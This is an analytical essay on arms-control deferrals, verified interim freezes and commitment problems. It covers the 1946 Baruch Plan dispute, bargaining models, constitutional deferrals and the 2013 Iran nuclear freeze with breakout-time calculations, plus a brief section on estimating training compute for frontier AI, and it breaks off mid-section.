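# Verified interim measures before a deferred decision in arms control, and their use for frontier AI

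## What it means to defer a decision until interim measures are verified

Rivals sometimes agree to a limited measure now and put off a larger decision until outsiders have verified that measure. For example, they might halt production at one plant and promise that, once outsiders have confirmed the halt, they will take up the harder question of whether the plant should exist at all. Governments have made such agreements in arms control and in peace settlements, and similar ones could limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Much depends on who has to move first, which the United States and the Soviet Union quarrelled over at the start of the atomic age.

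### The dispute of 1946

In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission and told it to work in separate stages. Completing each stage would "develop the necessary confidence of the world before the next stage is undertaken". The instruction did not specify which stage came first, and at the time only the United States had atomic bombs.

Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed as American delegate, presented the American plan on 14 June. His speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gives in full, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. No state could use its Security Council veto to shield a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but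 only after an adequate system of control was in effective operation, with punishments for violations. The system would be introduced in stages.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with a draft convention. It would have banned the production, storage and use of atomic weapons and required each party to destroy its whole stock within three months of the convention's entry into force. Parties would then have passed their own laws to punish violators. The draft, as the Marxists Internet Archive prints it, contains no article on inspection. According to Zaidi and Dafoe in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Gromyko did suggest a separate committee to see that states kept the agreement, but he put it under the Security Council, where the Soviet veto would apply.

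Baruch's plan took dangerous plants out of national hands, while Gromyko's left them there under a ban. The two governments also disagreed about whether the ban or the controls should come first, and this dispute outlasted part of their disagreement over content. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, written for the Wilson Center by the historian David Holloway using papers from Stalin's archive, shows that in November the foreign minister, Molotov, proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and that Stalin approved the proposal two days later. By June 1947 the Soviet Union was offering inspectors access to any atomic plant, with the right to weigh and analyse material and to demand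 explanations from governments. But the Soviet text still left control to a further convention that would build on the ban. In November 1948 Soviet delegates still had instructions to treat production quotas as useless unless a prohibition came with them.

From Moscow's point of view, control first was a bad bargain. The American plan began with a survey of uranium resources, so the Soviet Union would have exposed its secrets before the United States had given up much. The United States could then have withdrawn with little loss, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Molotov denounced the plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly, and American officials gave him some grounds for this in private. In a State Department record, Admiral Turner reminded colleagues that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs, only to dispose of them at a late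 stage under the terms of a treaty. Truman's Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, saw the difficulty. In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (July 1946), he asked the president how things would look to Americans if Russia had the bomb and they did not, and urged a treaty with "a definite sequence of events".

Starting with a ban looked no better from Washington. Three months after the convention took effect, the United States would have had no bombs and no way of knowing whether anyone else was building them. The US Energy Department's history (OSTI, *international control*) stresses that the United States had also sent most of its army home while Soviet troops remained in Europe. The fear of a secret programme was justified, since in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash effort to build a bomb. In findings he drafted for the Commission in December 1946, Baruch argued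 more generally that a ban alone cannot protect the states that keep it from those that evade it (Wilson Center, 1946).

Each government refused to give up something it could not get back in exchange for a promise the other would later have reason to break. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. On 31 December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for Baruch's proposals and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council.

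A different order of stages would probably not have saved the talks. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure had more causes than were needed to produce it, and that by the middle of 1946 the American administration was negotiating for propaganda purposes too. They also show that Washington had not always insisted on a strict sequence. In December 1945 the State Department had offered Moscow a version in which a new stage could begin before the previous one was complete. The 1946 talks are therefore weak evidence that order alone can prevent an agreement. They are better evidence for the narrower claim that two governments can both accept the principle of stages and still find no first stage that either is willing to enter.

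### The parts of the arrangement

A deferral of the kind at issue here is an agreement in which the parties carry out a limited, checkable measure now, name a larger decision that they will take later, and tie that decision to a finding that the measure has held. It has these parts:

- interim measure: the limited obligation that applies now, such as a freeze, which holds a programme at its present level without dismantling it
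- deferred decision: the political choice that the parties agree to make later
- verification: the gathering and judging of evidence that a party is doing what it agreed to do
- trigger: the stated condition that, once met, brings on the deferred decision or the next stage
- certifier: the person or body whose finding counts as proof that the trigger has been met
- order of concessions: who gives what, and when
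- deadline: the date by which the parties must decide
- default: what happens if that date passes without a decision

None of this requires the parties to trust each other. Sokov argues in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations* (2025) that the lack of trust is the reason to conclude verifiable treaties.

Arvia and Belmar are two invented states. Arvia has a factory that makes rocket engines, and Belmar, which fears the rockets, has closed its railway to Arvian trade. Belmar wants the factory demolished, and Arvia wants the railway reopened permanently. Neither government could get such a concession through its parliament this year, so they settle for less.

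The interim measure begins on 1 March, when Arvia stops the production line but keeps the machines. Inspectors from a third state seal the machines, count the finished engines and return every two weeks to verify that nothing has changed. A week after the machines are sealed, Belmar lets food trains through but keeps the rest of the closure in place. The order of concessions is therefore the factory first, then the food trains. The trigger is six months of standstill with no engine missing. The chief inspector is the certifier, and she reports on 1 September. If she finds that Arvia has met the condition, the two governments must meet and take the deferred decision about the factory and the railway by a deadline of 1 December. If they have decided nothing by then, the default is that the seals come off and the food trains stop.

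Small changes to these terms would alter the bargain. If the default were that the freeze continued and the food trains kept running, Belmar would have most of what it wanted without ever fully opening the railway, and it could let December pass. If Belmar's defence minister were the certifier, Arvia might do everything it had promised and never receive the finding. And if the text required only "adequate" inspection, with no count of engines and no date, the two governments would spend the autumn arguing about what "adequate" meant.

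The American plan of 1946 had that last defect. Its trigger was an adequate system in effective operation, but Baruch left the rules for moving from one stage to the next to a future charter, and in his speech he named neither a certifier nor a deadline. By default, the United States kept its bombs and made more as long as nobody had found the system adequate. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the stock rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. The plan also set no interim measure for the American side, not even a pause in manufacture while surveyors worked in Soviet mines. Gromyko's draft set a three-month deadline for destruction, but it gave nobody the job of certifying that a state had met it.

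### Three arrangements that look similar

A plain ceasefire also halts an activity immediately, and observers may monitor it. But if the agreement only requires the shooting to end, compliance does not trigger a further decision, because the parties have not named one. The ceasefire may hold for decades without resolving the dispute.

The parties to a phased treaty make every decision by the time they sign, and spread only the implementation over time. For example, the Soviet Union's draft convention on reducing armaments, published by the League of Nations in 1928, gave states one year to prepare and another to make the cuts. Inspectors can be as important here as in a deferral, and they may find that a party has broken the treaty, but the negotiators have left no decision that depends on the findings. By contrast, the freeze that Iran accepted in 2013, while talks on a lasting nuclear agreement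 continued, was a true deferral.

A moratorium without checks comes closest, and the standard case is the halt in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961. McDonnell's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts that on 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same during talks on a test ban treaty. The halt began seven months later, after many hurried tests, and lasted nearly three years, into the next American presidency. The parties had a later decision in view, the treaty, but they had no agreed way to verify a halt, so no finding could bring that decision closer. Moscow resumed testing in September 1961. The missing checks do not explain the collapse on their own, since the Soviet tests were not a secret violation that inspectors might have caught, and McDonnell also points to domestic pressure to resume testing and to the contest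 for public opinion. The doubts about verification harmed the treaty talks.

### How inspectors verify

Inspection normally starts with a declaration, in which a state lists its sites, equipment and materials. Inspectors then check the list against what they find. They go through operating records, count items and measure material, often with instruments that identify nuclear material without opening or destroying it. Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks civilian nuclear programmes, learn to use such instruments at Los Alamos, as Summerscales describes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026). Between visits, inspectors rely on seals, which break or change visibly if someone opens a door but do not lock it, and on cameras, which record who came near. They can also look for signs of earlier activity by wiping a surface with a cloth, which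 a laboratory searches for particles that can show, for example, how highly a plant has enriched uranium. Inspectors use all these tools at places they can enter. For the rest of the country, they depend on satellite images, which can show new buildings, traffic or waste heat, and on samples of air that has drifted across borders.

The tools also have to be quick. Baruch estimated in 1946 that a state which seized an international plant might produce a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Arms controllers now call such an interval breakout time, meaning the time a party would need to reach a forbidden capability if it abandoned its limits today. An inspection that uncovers cheating after that time has passed comes too late to help. McDonnell advises negotiators to make verification invasive enough to catch cheating in time, but not so invasive that it turns into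 intelligence collection and gives one side an advantage. The Soviet Union raised the same concern about intrusiveness when it objected to Baruch's survey of uranium.

### What it takes to train a frontier AI system

A frontier AI system is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program feeds the model enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. This takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, connected by fast links in data centres that need a lot of power and cooling. Engineers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

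There are two rough ways to arrive at the total for a training run. One starts from the hardware:

total FLOP ≈ number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed in real use × seconds

A chip such as Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If 100,000 of them work at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, the total comes to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The other way starts from the model, and for common designs it is

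total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of word fragments in the training data

A compute cap would limit the total computation that may go into training a system. Training a model with a trillion parameters, all of them used at every step, on 50 trillion fragments of text takes 3 × 10^26 operations. An inspector who knew the chips and their running time could calculate the same total from them, and so test what a developer said about its model.

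The count has gaps because developers also use computation for later rounds of training, in which the model practises tasks and receives a score, and for running finished models for customers. All of this can happen on the same chips, so a busy data centre does not prove that a forbidden training run is under way. Zaidi and Dafoe add that outsiders can detect a nuclear test or a missile deployment more easily than progress in AI, most of which takes place in private companies. Chips and data centres are at least large and expensive, but the finished weights are a file that anyone with access can copy to another site. A freeze on new training therefore leaves every system already trained in working order.

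## Why negotiators put off the hardest decision

A freeze requires both sides to give something up and leaves the main dispute open, so governments need a reason to prefer it to a full settlement. Arvia and Belmar, the two invented states, preferred it because neither parliament would have approved the final concession this year. Political scientists, economists and constitutional lawyers have worked out more general reasons. The parties may lack information they will get later, or have no way to make their promises believable. They may want to test each other while the stakes are low. Or they may disagree so deeply that trying to settle everything would leave them with no agreement. Each reason implies conditions under which a deferral will fail.

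### Waiting for information

Governments often sign agreements without knowing who will gain most from them. *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models states that learn how an agreement divides the gains only by living under it. The less they know at the start, the more they want a short agreement that they can renegotiate. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) draws on data about treaty duration and treats a time limit as insurance against events that no government controls. Coffee producers used such a limit in 1962. Brazil and Colombia wanted export quotas that would lock in their dominance, while African states, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. They agreed on quotas for a limited period, after which they would renegotiate.

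Negotiators who decide too early can also decide wrongly. *Deciding not to decide* (Ginsburg and Dixon, 2011), a study of constitutions that leave questions to later legislation, calls the harm from such mistakes "error costs". In South Africa, the main obstacle to a constitutional clause on land had been a dispute between the National Party, which defended existing property rights, and the African National Congress, part of which wanted redistribution. By 1996 the drafters also feared that land reform might damage food supplies and export earnings in ways nobody could forecast. They put a duty in the constitution to widen access to land but left the method to parliament, which could then change its grant schemes as evidence came in.

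Waiting is useful only if the parties can interpret what happens in the meantime. Koremenos points out that outcomes also vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, which makes it harder to learn how the agreement is working. If Arvia launches fewer rockets during the standstill because of a fuel shortage, Belmar learns little about the value of a freeze. Inspectors can supply better information, such as whether Arvia lets them in on time and whether the seals hold. If the parties defer a decision because they lack information, the deferral should therefore fail when the interim period produces no evidence relevant to that decision.

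### Promises that neither side can make binding

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when a settlement would spare them both the losses of war. Part of his answer is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it. The other part is the commitment problem, in which states cannot trust each other to keep a settlement. Waiting does not solve this problem, but splitting the bargain into steps can help, because neither side then has to risk everything before it has seen the other carry out its part.

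Suppose each side can make a concession that sets it back by 60 and benefits the other by 100. If both concede, each gains 40. But if they exchange the concessions all at once, a side that cheats avoids the loss of 60 and forfeits no future gains, because no exchanges remain. Both sides can work this out, so neither concedes.

Now they split the exchange into ten equal steps. At each step a side pays 6 and receives 10, a net gain of 4. Both move at the same time, each learns before the next step whether the other has cheated, and any cheating ends the exchange for good. A side that cheats at step 1 saves 6 and forfeits nine later steps worth 4 each, 36 in all. At step k, cheating still saves 6, but it forfeits only 4 × (10 − k), on the assumption that the remaining steps would have gone ahead:

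| Step | Saved by cheating | Forfeited if nothing follows step 10 | Forfeited if a benefit of 6 continues after step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| 5 | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If nothing follows step 10, the exchange unravels from the end. A side loses nothing by cheating at step 10, so each side expects the other to cheat there. Even if step 10 were safe, cheating at step 9 would forfeit only 4, and since step 10 isn't safe, it forfeits nothing. The same reasoning then applies to step 8, and so on back to step 1. Dividing the exchange into smaller steps does not solve this problem. With a hundred steps, a side gives up only 0.6 in the last one, but it still loses nothing by cheating there.

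The exchange can survive if something valuable to both states, such as trade between them, continues after the last step and would end if either cheated. If this benefit is worth V to each state, cooperation holds at step k when 4 × (10 − k) + V is at least 6. This condition is hardest to meet at step 10, where only V remains, so V must be at least 6. Cooperation then holds at the earlier steps too.

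Real deferrals need a larger V than this, because they leave the largest concession until last. If the parties make five concessions of 6 each and then one of 30, V has to be at least 30. Slow verification also raises the required V. If inspectors need three steps to discover cheating, a side can start cheating at step 8 and avoid 18 in concessions before anyone stops the exchange, so V has to be at least 18. Elections can reduce V. Buisseret and Bernhardt, in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, analyse talks in which one government may lose office and its successor may not honour what it signed. If a continuing benefit of 8 has an even chance of surviving the next election, it counts as 4, which is too little for the ten-step exchange.

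A deferral can thus run smoothly for years and fail when the final concession is due. Compliance in the early steps is weak evidence that a side will comply in the last one, because the incentives are different. The calculation assumes that both sides know which step is the last. If they expect to keep dealing with each other indefinitely, there is no fixed last step from which cooperation can unravel.

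For this reason, theorists of cooperation had regarded a long common future as good for agreements. Fearon qualified that view in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). In his model, states first bargain over terms and then have to enforce the deal in a repeated game where each side could gain in the short run by cheating. A long future makes enforcement easier, but it also gives states a reason to bargain harder, and so to delay agreement, because they will live with the terms for longer. For example, suppose better terms are worth an extra 1 a year to a government, and holding out for them means losing 5. Holding out is not worthwhile for a three-year agreement, where the better terms would bring in only 3, but it is for a thirty-year agreement, where they would bring in 30.

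Parties can agree sooner on a short interim measure because less depends on its terms. But if they suspect that those terms will become permanent, they have reason to bargain over them as hard as they would over a treaty. Even if they agree quickly, they have only postponed the hard bargaining over the permanent terms.

### Small risks first

Moving in steps also helps each party learn whether the other intends to cooperate. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* models two partners who are each unsure whether the other means to cooperate or betray. They jointly choose how much to put at stake, and each then repeatedly decides whether to cooperate. In the most efficient arrangements, they generally start small and raise the stakes over time, and partners with different intentions soon act differently. Partners who both want to cooperate can do so however pessimistic they were at the start.

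Cheating does little damage while the stakes are low. But the stakes have to rise gradually, because a partner who expects a large gain soon has a reason to comply until it arrives. This is a problem when a deferral jumps from a modest freeze to a very large decision. Belmar would learn little from six quiet months at the engine factory if the railway permanently reopened straight afterwards.

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) works out when a risky gesture can build trust, and applies the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's policy at the end of the Cold War. He finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Suppose a gesture loses a state 15 points whatever the response, and has an even chance of a friendly one. A state that wants lasting cooperation worth 40 gains 5 on average. A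 state that plans to exploit the response for a quick gain of 20 loses 5 on average, so it won't make the gesture. If the quick gain were 60, both kinds of state would make the gesture, and an observer couldn't tell them apart. Similarly, a government that freezes an obsolete plant it was about to close reveals nothing about its intentions, because either kind of state would do the same.

In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) test Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and report strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. This makes it more plausible that people reason the way the model describes. However, laboratory subjects do not risk invasion or have to persuade a parliament or a general staff.

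### Disagreements too deep to settle at the founding

Sometimes the parties have all the information they need and still cannot agree. Ginsburg and Dixon call the difficulty of reaching agreement "decision costs". Agreement is harder when groups hold out for better terms, conceal what they would accept, have old grievances or face a tight timetable. Drafters can make it easier by agreeing that a constitution should address a matter but leaving the content to a later legislature. In Kenya, supporters and opponents of abortion both wanted rules on it, but they disagreed completely about what the rules should be. When the drafters of the 2010 constitution put a rule in the text, churches campaigned against the whole document. It passed with 67 per cent of the vote, though many observers had feared that it would fail.

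Constitutions often defer decisions explicitly. Of the 981 that Ginsburg and Dixon examined, about 59 per cent left at least one of 120 listed questions to ordinary law. Each additional clause of this kind was associated with a roughly 5 per cent lower risk of the constitution ending at any given time, after controlling for wealth, democracy and several other factors. This is only modest support for deferring a bitter dispute, because it is a correlation and many of the clauses cover fairly routine matters such as legislators' salaries.

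Ginsburg and Dixon's case histories are closer to arms control. The drafters of Brazil's 1988 constitution were divided between a presidential and a parliamentary system. Supporters of a presidency won agreement by promising a review after five years, and a 1993 plebiscite produced no mandate for change. Iraq's constitution called for a committee to propose amendments within four months, but forming the committee took nearly a year, and its proposals were still stuck in parliament when Ginsburg and Dixon wrote. They conclude that an early review may only postpone the quarrel without leaving time for it to ease. *Living to Fight Another Day* (Dixon and Issacharoff, 2016) describes the same danger when courts postpone a ruling and the conflict turns out to be inevitable.

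Two sides may also agree to defer because each expects to be stronger later. At the American constitutional convention, southern delegates accepted that Congress could regulate commerce by simple majority, in exchange for a twenty-year bar on interference with the slave trade. Some historians think the delegates expected population growth in the south-west to give them control of Congress by the time the bar expired. The population grew in the north-west instead. Conflicting forecasts can produce an agreement, but at least one side will be disappointed when the date arrives and will then have a reason to resist the deferred decision.

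The comparison with constitutions is limited because a constitution sets up a legislature that can settle the open question by majority vote, even if the losing side objects. Rival states usually have no such body above them, so either can block the later decision. If they deferred it only because they disagreed too deeply, the deferral will probably fail unless something changes their positions before the deadline.

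### When the interim measure weakens one side

The main argument against deferral is that the interim measure can change the later bargain. The more a party can secure for itself if the talks fail, the more it can demand in them. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) examines disputes in which what the parties are dividing also affects their strength in the next round. Weapons are an obvious case, since a state that gives up some missiles now will have fewer to bargain with later.

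Suppose a final settlement between Arvia and Belmar would be worth 100 in total, and that each could secure 30 without one. The settlement adds 40, and if they split this evenly, each ends up with 50. Now let an interim measure reduce Arvia's fallback to 10 while Belmar's stays at 30. The settlement adds 60, so Arvia gets 10 + 30 = 40 and Belmar gets 60. In general, with fallbacks a and b,

Arvia's share = (100 + a − b) / 2

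For every 2 points that Arvia loses from its fallback, it loses 1 point in the final settlement. Belmar can promise to ignore its new advantage, but once it has the advantage, it has no reason to keep that promise. Arvia will foresee this, so it may refuse the interim measure, or accept it and hedge, for instance by hiding engines before the inspectors count them. If the inspectors find the hidden engines, Belmar will take them as proof of bad faith, even if Arvia only wanted to protect its position in the talks.

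The parties can try to restore the balance. Belmar could give Arvia something worth at least 10 in advance, which might be the purpose of the food trains. It could also accept a measure that lowers its own fallback by 20, which would return the split to 50 each. Or they could choose a measure that Arvia can undo, such as sealing the machines instead of scrapping them. But a measure that is easy to undo gives Belmar less protection, because the breakout time stays short. It may also become harder to undo over time if Arvia's engineers leave for other jobs.

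If this argument is right, deferrals are most likely to fail when the interim measure is one-sided and hard to reverse, as the 1946 uranium survey would have been for the Soviet Union. Whichever side gains from the interim period would also delay, since its share of the final settlement improves while it waits.

### What inspectors might reveal to an attacker

Verification can also weaken a side's fallback. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors who see enough to deter cheating may also see where a base is vulnerable or how few reserves it has. Their government may then do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement.

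In the model, state B can arm in secret and state A tries to detect it. B has no reason to cheat covertly if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

In each period, λ is the chance that B's secret effort produces the weapon, τ is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the effort. S is the value the agreement creates, all of which A could offer B as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than after punishment, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward B risks losing, and the right side is what B can expect to gain by cheating.

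If λ = 0.2, S = 10, k = 2 and G = 50, and we ignore the discount, the right side is 8 and the left side is 2 + 8τ, so A has to detect at least 75 per cent of attempts. If its satellites and spies detect only 40 per cent, it needs inspectors inside B. But if inspections thorough enough to detect more than 60 per cent would also reveal so much that A would prefer to attack, no level of inspection would satisfy both states. If A would prefer to attack only when inspections detected more than 85 per cent, the two states could agree on any detection rate between 75 and 85 per cent. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

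If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the states in this model could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. The severity of the trade-off between transparency and security depends on what inspectors have to look at and what else is in the same place. Inspections must be more intrusive for small items that a state can make quickly at many sites, and for military goods that resemble civilian ones. The second problem is common because almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception*.

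Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of such large ships. They reached no agreement on armies or aircraft, because verifying those limits would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspection partly to hide that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify limits on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such access to its own sites. The treaty that followed in 1987 used narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile plant that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

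Coe and Vaynman's hardest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors needed access to presidential palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes, but that office also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at such sites, and the United States took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings support the view that he was trying to protect himself. Coe and Vaynman claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between inspection and security. That is less certain, because the United States also wanted to remove the regime, and Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

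The trade-off can become more or less severe. Better satellites reduce the need for inspectors. A trusted third party could report on compliance and keep everything else secret, although the CIA reportedly penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq. Domestic politics also matters. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. In this account, rivals that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

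Deferring a decision is risky because the interim measure may be much easier to inspect than the final one. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, with a ban on turning it into weapons. Inspectors can check the production ban at a few large plants. Checking the weapons ban could take them into many military bases, where they would see far more that might help an attacker. Two governments could therefore carry out the production ban to both sides' satisfaction and still find no way to inspect the weapons ban that both could accept.

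## Freezing Iran's nuclear programme while talks continued

In November 2013, Iran and six other governments agreed on a freeze that began with activities inspectors could check at a few large plants. They left open how much uranium Iran would be allowed to enrich in the long run, how long the limits would last and when sanctions would end. The freeze held for two years and led to a full agreement, which later collapsed.

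Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while a bomb normally takes about 90 per cent. Iran enriched uranium at Natanz and Fordow, and was building a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium for a bomb.

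### The terms of the freeze

Iran and the E3+3 (China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States) agreed to the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013). Under the plan, Iran would stop enriching uranium above 5 per cent for six months. Of its uranium gas already enriched to 20 per cent, it would dilute half to 5 per cent or less and turn the other half into oxide, a solid it could use as fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. It also promised not to build a line for turning the oxide back into gas.

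Iran promised to make no "further advances" at Natanz, Fordow or Arak, a vague phrase that the negotiators defined in footnotes. At Natanz, Iran would install no more centrifuges and feed no uranium into the idle ones. At Fordow, it would keep 12 of the 16 cascades (groups of linked centrifuges) out of operation and would not connect cascades to each other. At Arak, it would bring in no fuel or heavy water and install none of the remaining components. Another footnote limited centrifuge production to replacements for damaged machines, since Iran could otherwise have stockpiled new ones while the number at Natanz stayed the same.

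Iran continued to enrich uranium up to 5 per cent and to do research. To keep its stock of enriched uranium gas from growing, it would convert newly enriched material to oxide, but only once it had finished building the conversion plant. Inspectors gained daily access to Natanz and Fordow to collect camera recordings, and could also visit centrifuge workshops and uranium mines and mills.

In return, the other governments stopped pressing Iran's remaining oil customers to buy less. They suspended sanctions on petrochemicals, precious metals and the car industry, licensed spare parts for airliners and opened a payment channel for food and medicine. They also let Iran bring home an agreed amount of its oil revenue from foreign banks, in instalments that they could stop if Iran stopped complying. Most sanctions stayed in place, and the suspended ones were easy to restore.

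The deferred decision was a "comprehensive solution", which the parties aimed to negotiate and begin carrying out within a year. It would settle the scale, location and duration of enrichment and lift all the nuclear sanctions. The IAEA's reports could show that the freeze was holding, but no finding by inspectors would trigger the solution automatically, because the governments still had to agree on everything else. Both sides' measures would lapse after six months unless the parties renewed them.

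### Working out breakout time

For uranium, analysts usually measure breakout time up to the point where a state has enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. They divide the work of enrichment by the rate at which the centrifuges can do it:

breakout time = separative work needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year)

Separative work units (SWU) reflect both the quantity of material and how far it is enriched. In March 2015 the Washington Institute, an American think tank, estimated that one bomb needs about 27 kg of weapon-grade uranium, which takes about 5,000 SWU to make from natural uranium. Iran had about 9,000 first-generation centrifuges running, and each did between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. At the higher rate, they would need 5,000 ÷ 9,000 = 0.56 years, or just under seven months, to make enough for one bomb.

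But Iran didn't have to start from natural uranium. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. To reach 3.5 per cent, the machines have to remove about 800 of the other atoms. To reach 20 per cent they remove another 165, and from there to 90 per cent only 27 more. *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), a critique from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, calls low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work", a phrase borrowed from the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser.

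The standard formula for that work is

separative work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), with V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in them. The table applies the formula to 27 kg of product at 90 per cent uranium-235. It assumes that each centrifuge provides 1 SWU per year and that, where the feed is already enriched, the waste has the same share of uranium-235 as natural uranium. The row for natural uranium uses the Washington Institute's figure.

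| Starting material | Work needed | Uranium needed | Time with 9,000 centrifuges | Time with 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,000 SWU | plentiful | 6.7 months | 11.9 months |
| 3.5 per cent | 1,460 SWU | 860 kg | 1.9 months | 3.5 months |
| 20 per cent | 420 SWU | 125 kg | 17 days | 1 month |

When the freeze took effect, Iran held 209.1 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to 20 per cent, which contained about 141 kg of uranium, and several tonnes of the gas enriched to up to 5 per cent.

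The right-hand column assumes the 5,060 centrifuges that the 2015 agreement allowed Iran to use for enrichment. With the old stocks still in the country, that limit would have left a breakout time of one to three and a half months, so the agreement also capped the stock at 300 kg of gas enriched to 3.67 per cent, which contains 203 kg of uranium. Enriching that stock further would yield only 6.7 kg of the 27 kg needed and take about 350 SWU. Iran would have to make the other 20.3 kg from natural uranium, which would take about 3,760 SWU. The centrifuges would need just under 10 months to do the total of 4,110 SWU at 1 SWU a year each, or 13 months at 0.75 SWU.

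According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), American negotiators had instructions to raise breakout time from weeks to one year. The estimate above is longer or shorter than that target depending on how well the centrifuges are assumed to work. Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* puts the resulting breakout time at more than a year. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives one year for 5,060 centrifuges, which is close to the table's figure for natural uranium, and 10 months if Iran used all 6,104 it could keep installed.

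Other assumptions matter as much. In *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Underestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon*, the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that tracks nuclear programmes, criticised an Iranian study for starting from natural uranium and counting only the 9,000 running centrifuges. Another 9,000 stood idle, and using them would halve the times in the table. In practice, breakout would take longer than calculated because cascades lose material and engineers need time to rearrange them. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to build a weapon, and it covers only known plants. Defense One notes that breakout would take much longer if Iran used only secret sites.

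### Why the 20 per cent stock went first

The institute's own estimate from autumn 2013, which Israel Hayom (2013) reported, allowed for existing equipment and stocks. Iran could have produced enough for a bomb in 1.0 to 1.6 months if it used all its 20 per cent gas, and in 1.9 to 2.2 months if it used only the 3.5 per cent material. Removing the more enriched stock therefore added roughly a month at most. The gain was modest, but it required removing only a couple of hundred kilograms of gas and dismantling no centrifuges. Iran would have had to give up several tonnes of the less enriched stock for a similar effect.

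The 20 per cent stock was also the part whose growth mattered most. *Iran's Enrichment Pace*, from the United States Institute of Peace, includes an earlier estimate that every addition to this stock shortened breakout time, even while it was too small to make a bomb by itself. By January 2014, the stock was just large enough to do so, according to the formula above.

Iran's concession was small. Iran had already been converting some of its 20 per cent enriched uranium gas to oxide, so the stock of gas was 185.8 kg in August 2013, only about 4 kg more than in May, according to the Arms Control Association's *The August IAEA Report on Iran*. The oxide had a civilian use as reactor fuel, and Iran kept the machines that could enrich more uranium to 20 per cent. In Kydd's terms, a concession this small is weak evidence of whether a government is trustworthy, but it removed the shortest route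 to a bomb while the talks went on.

### Two years of monthly reports

The IAEA got its mandate to monitor the freeze after the signing. The seven governments requested the monitoring in a joint letter of 13 January 2014, and the agency's board endorsed the task on 24 January, according to the IAEA (2014). The freeze had already taken effect on 20 January.

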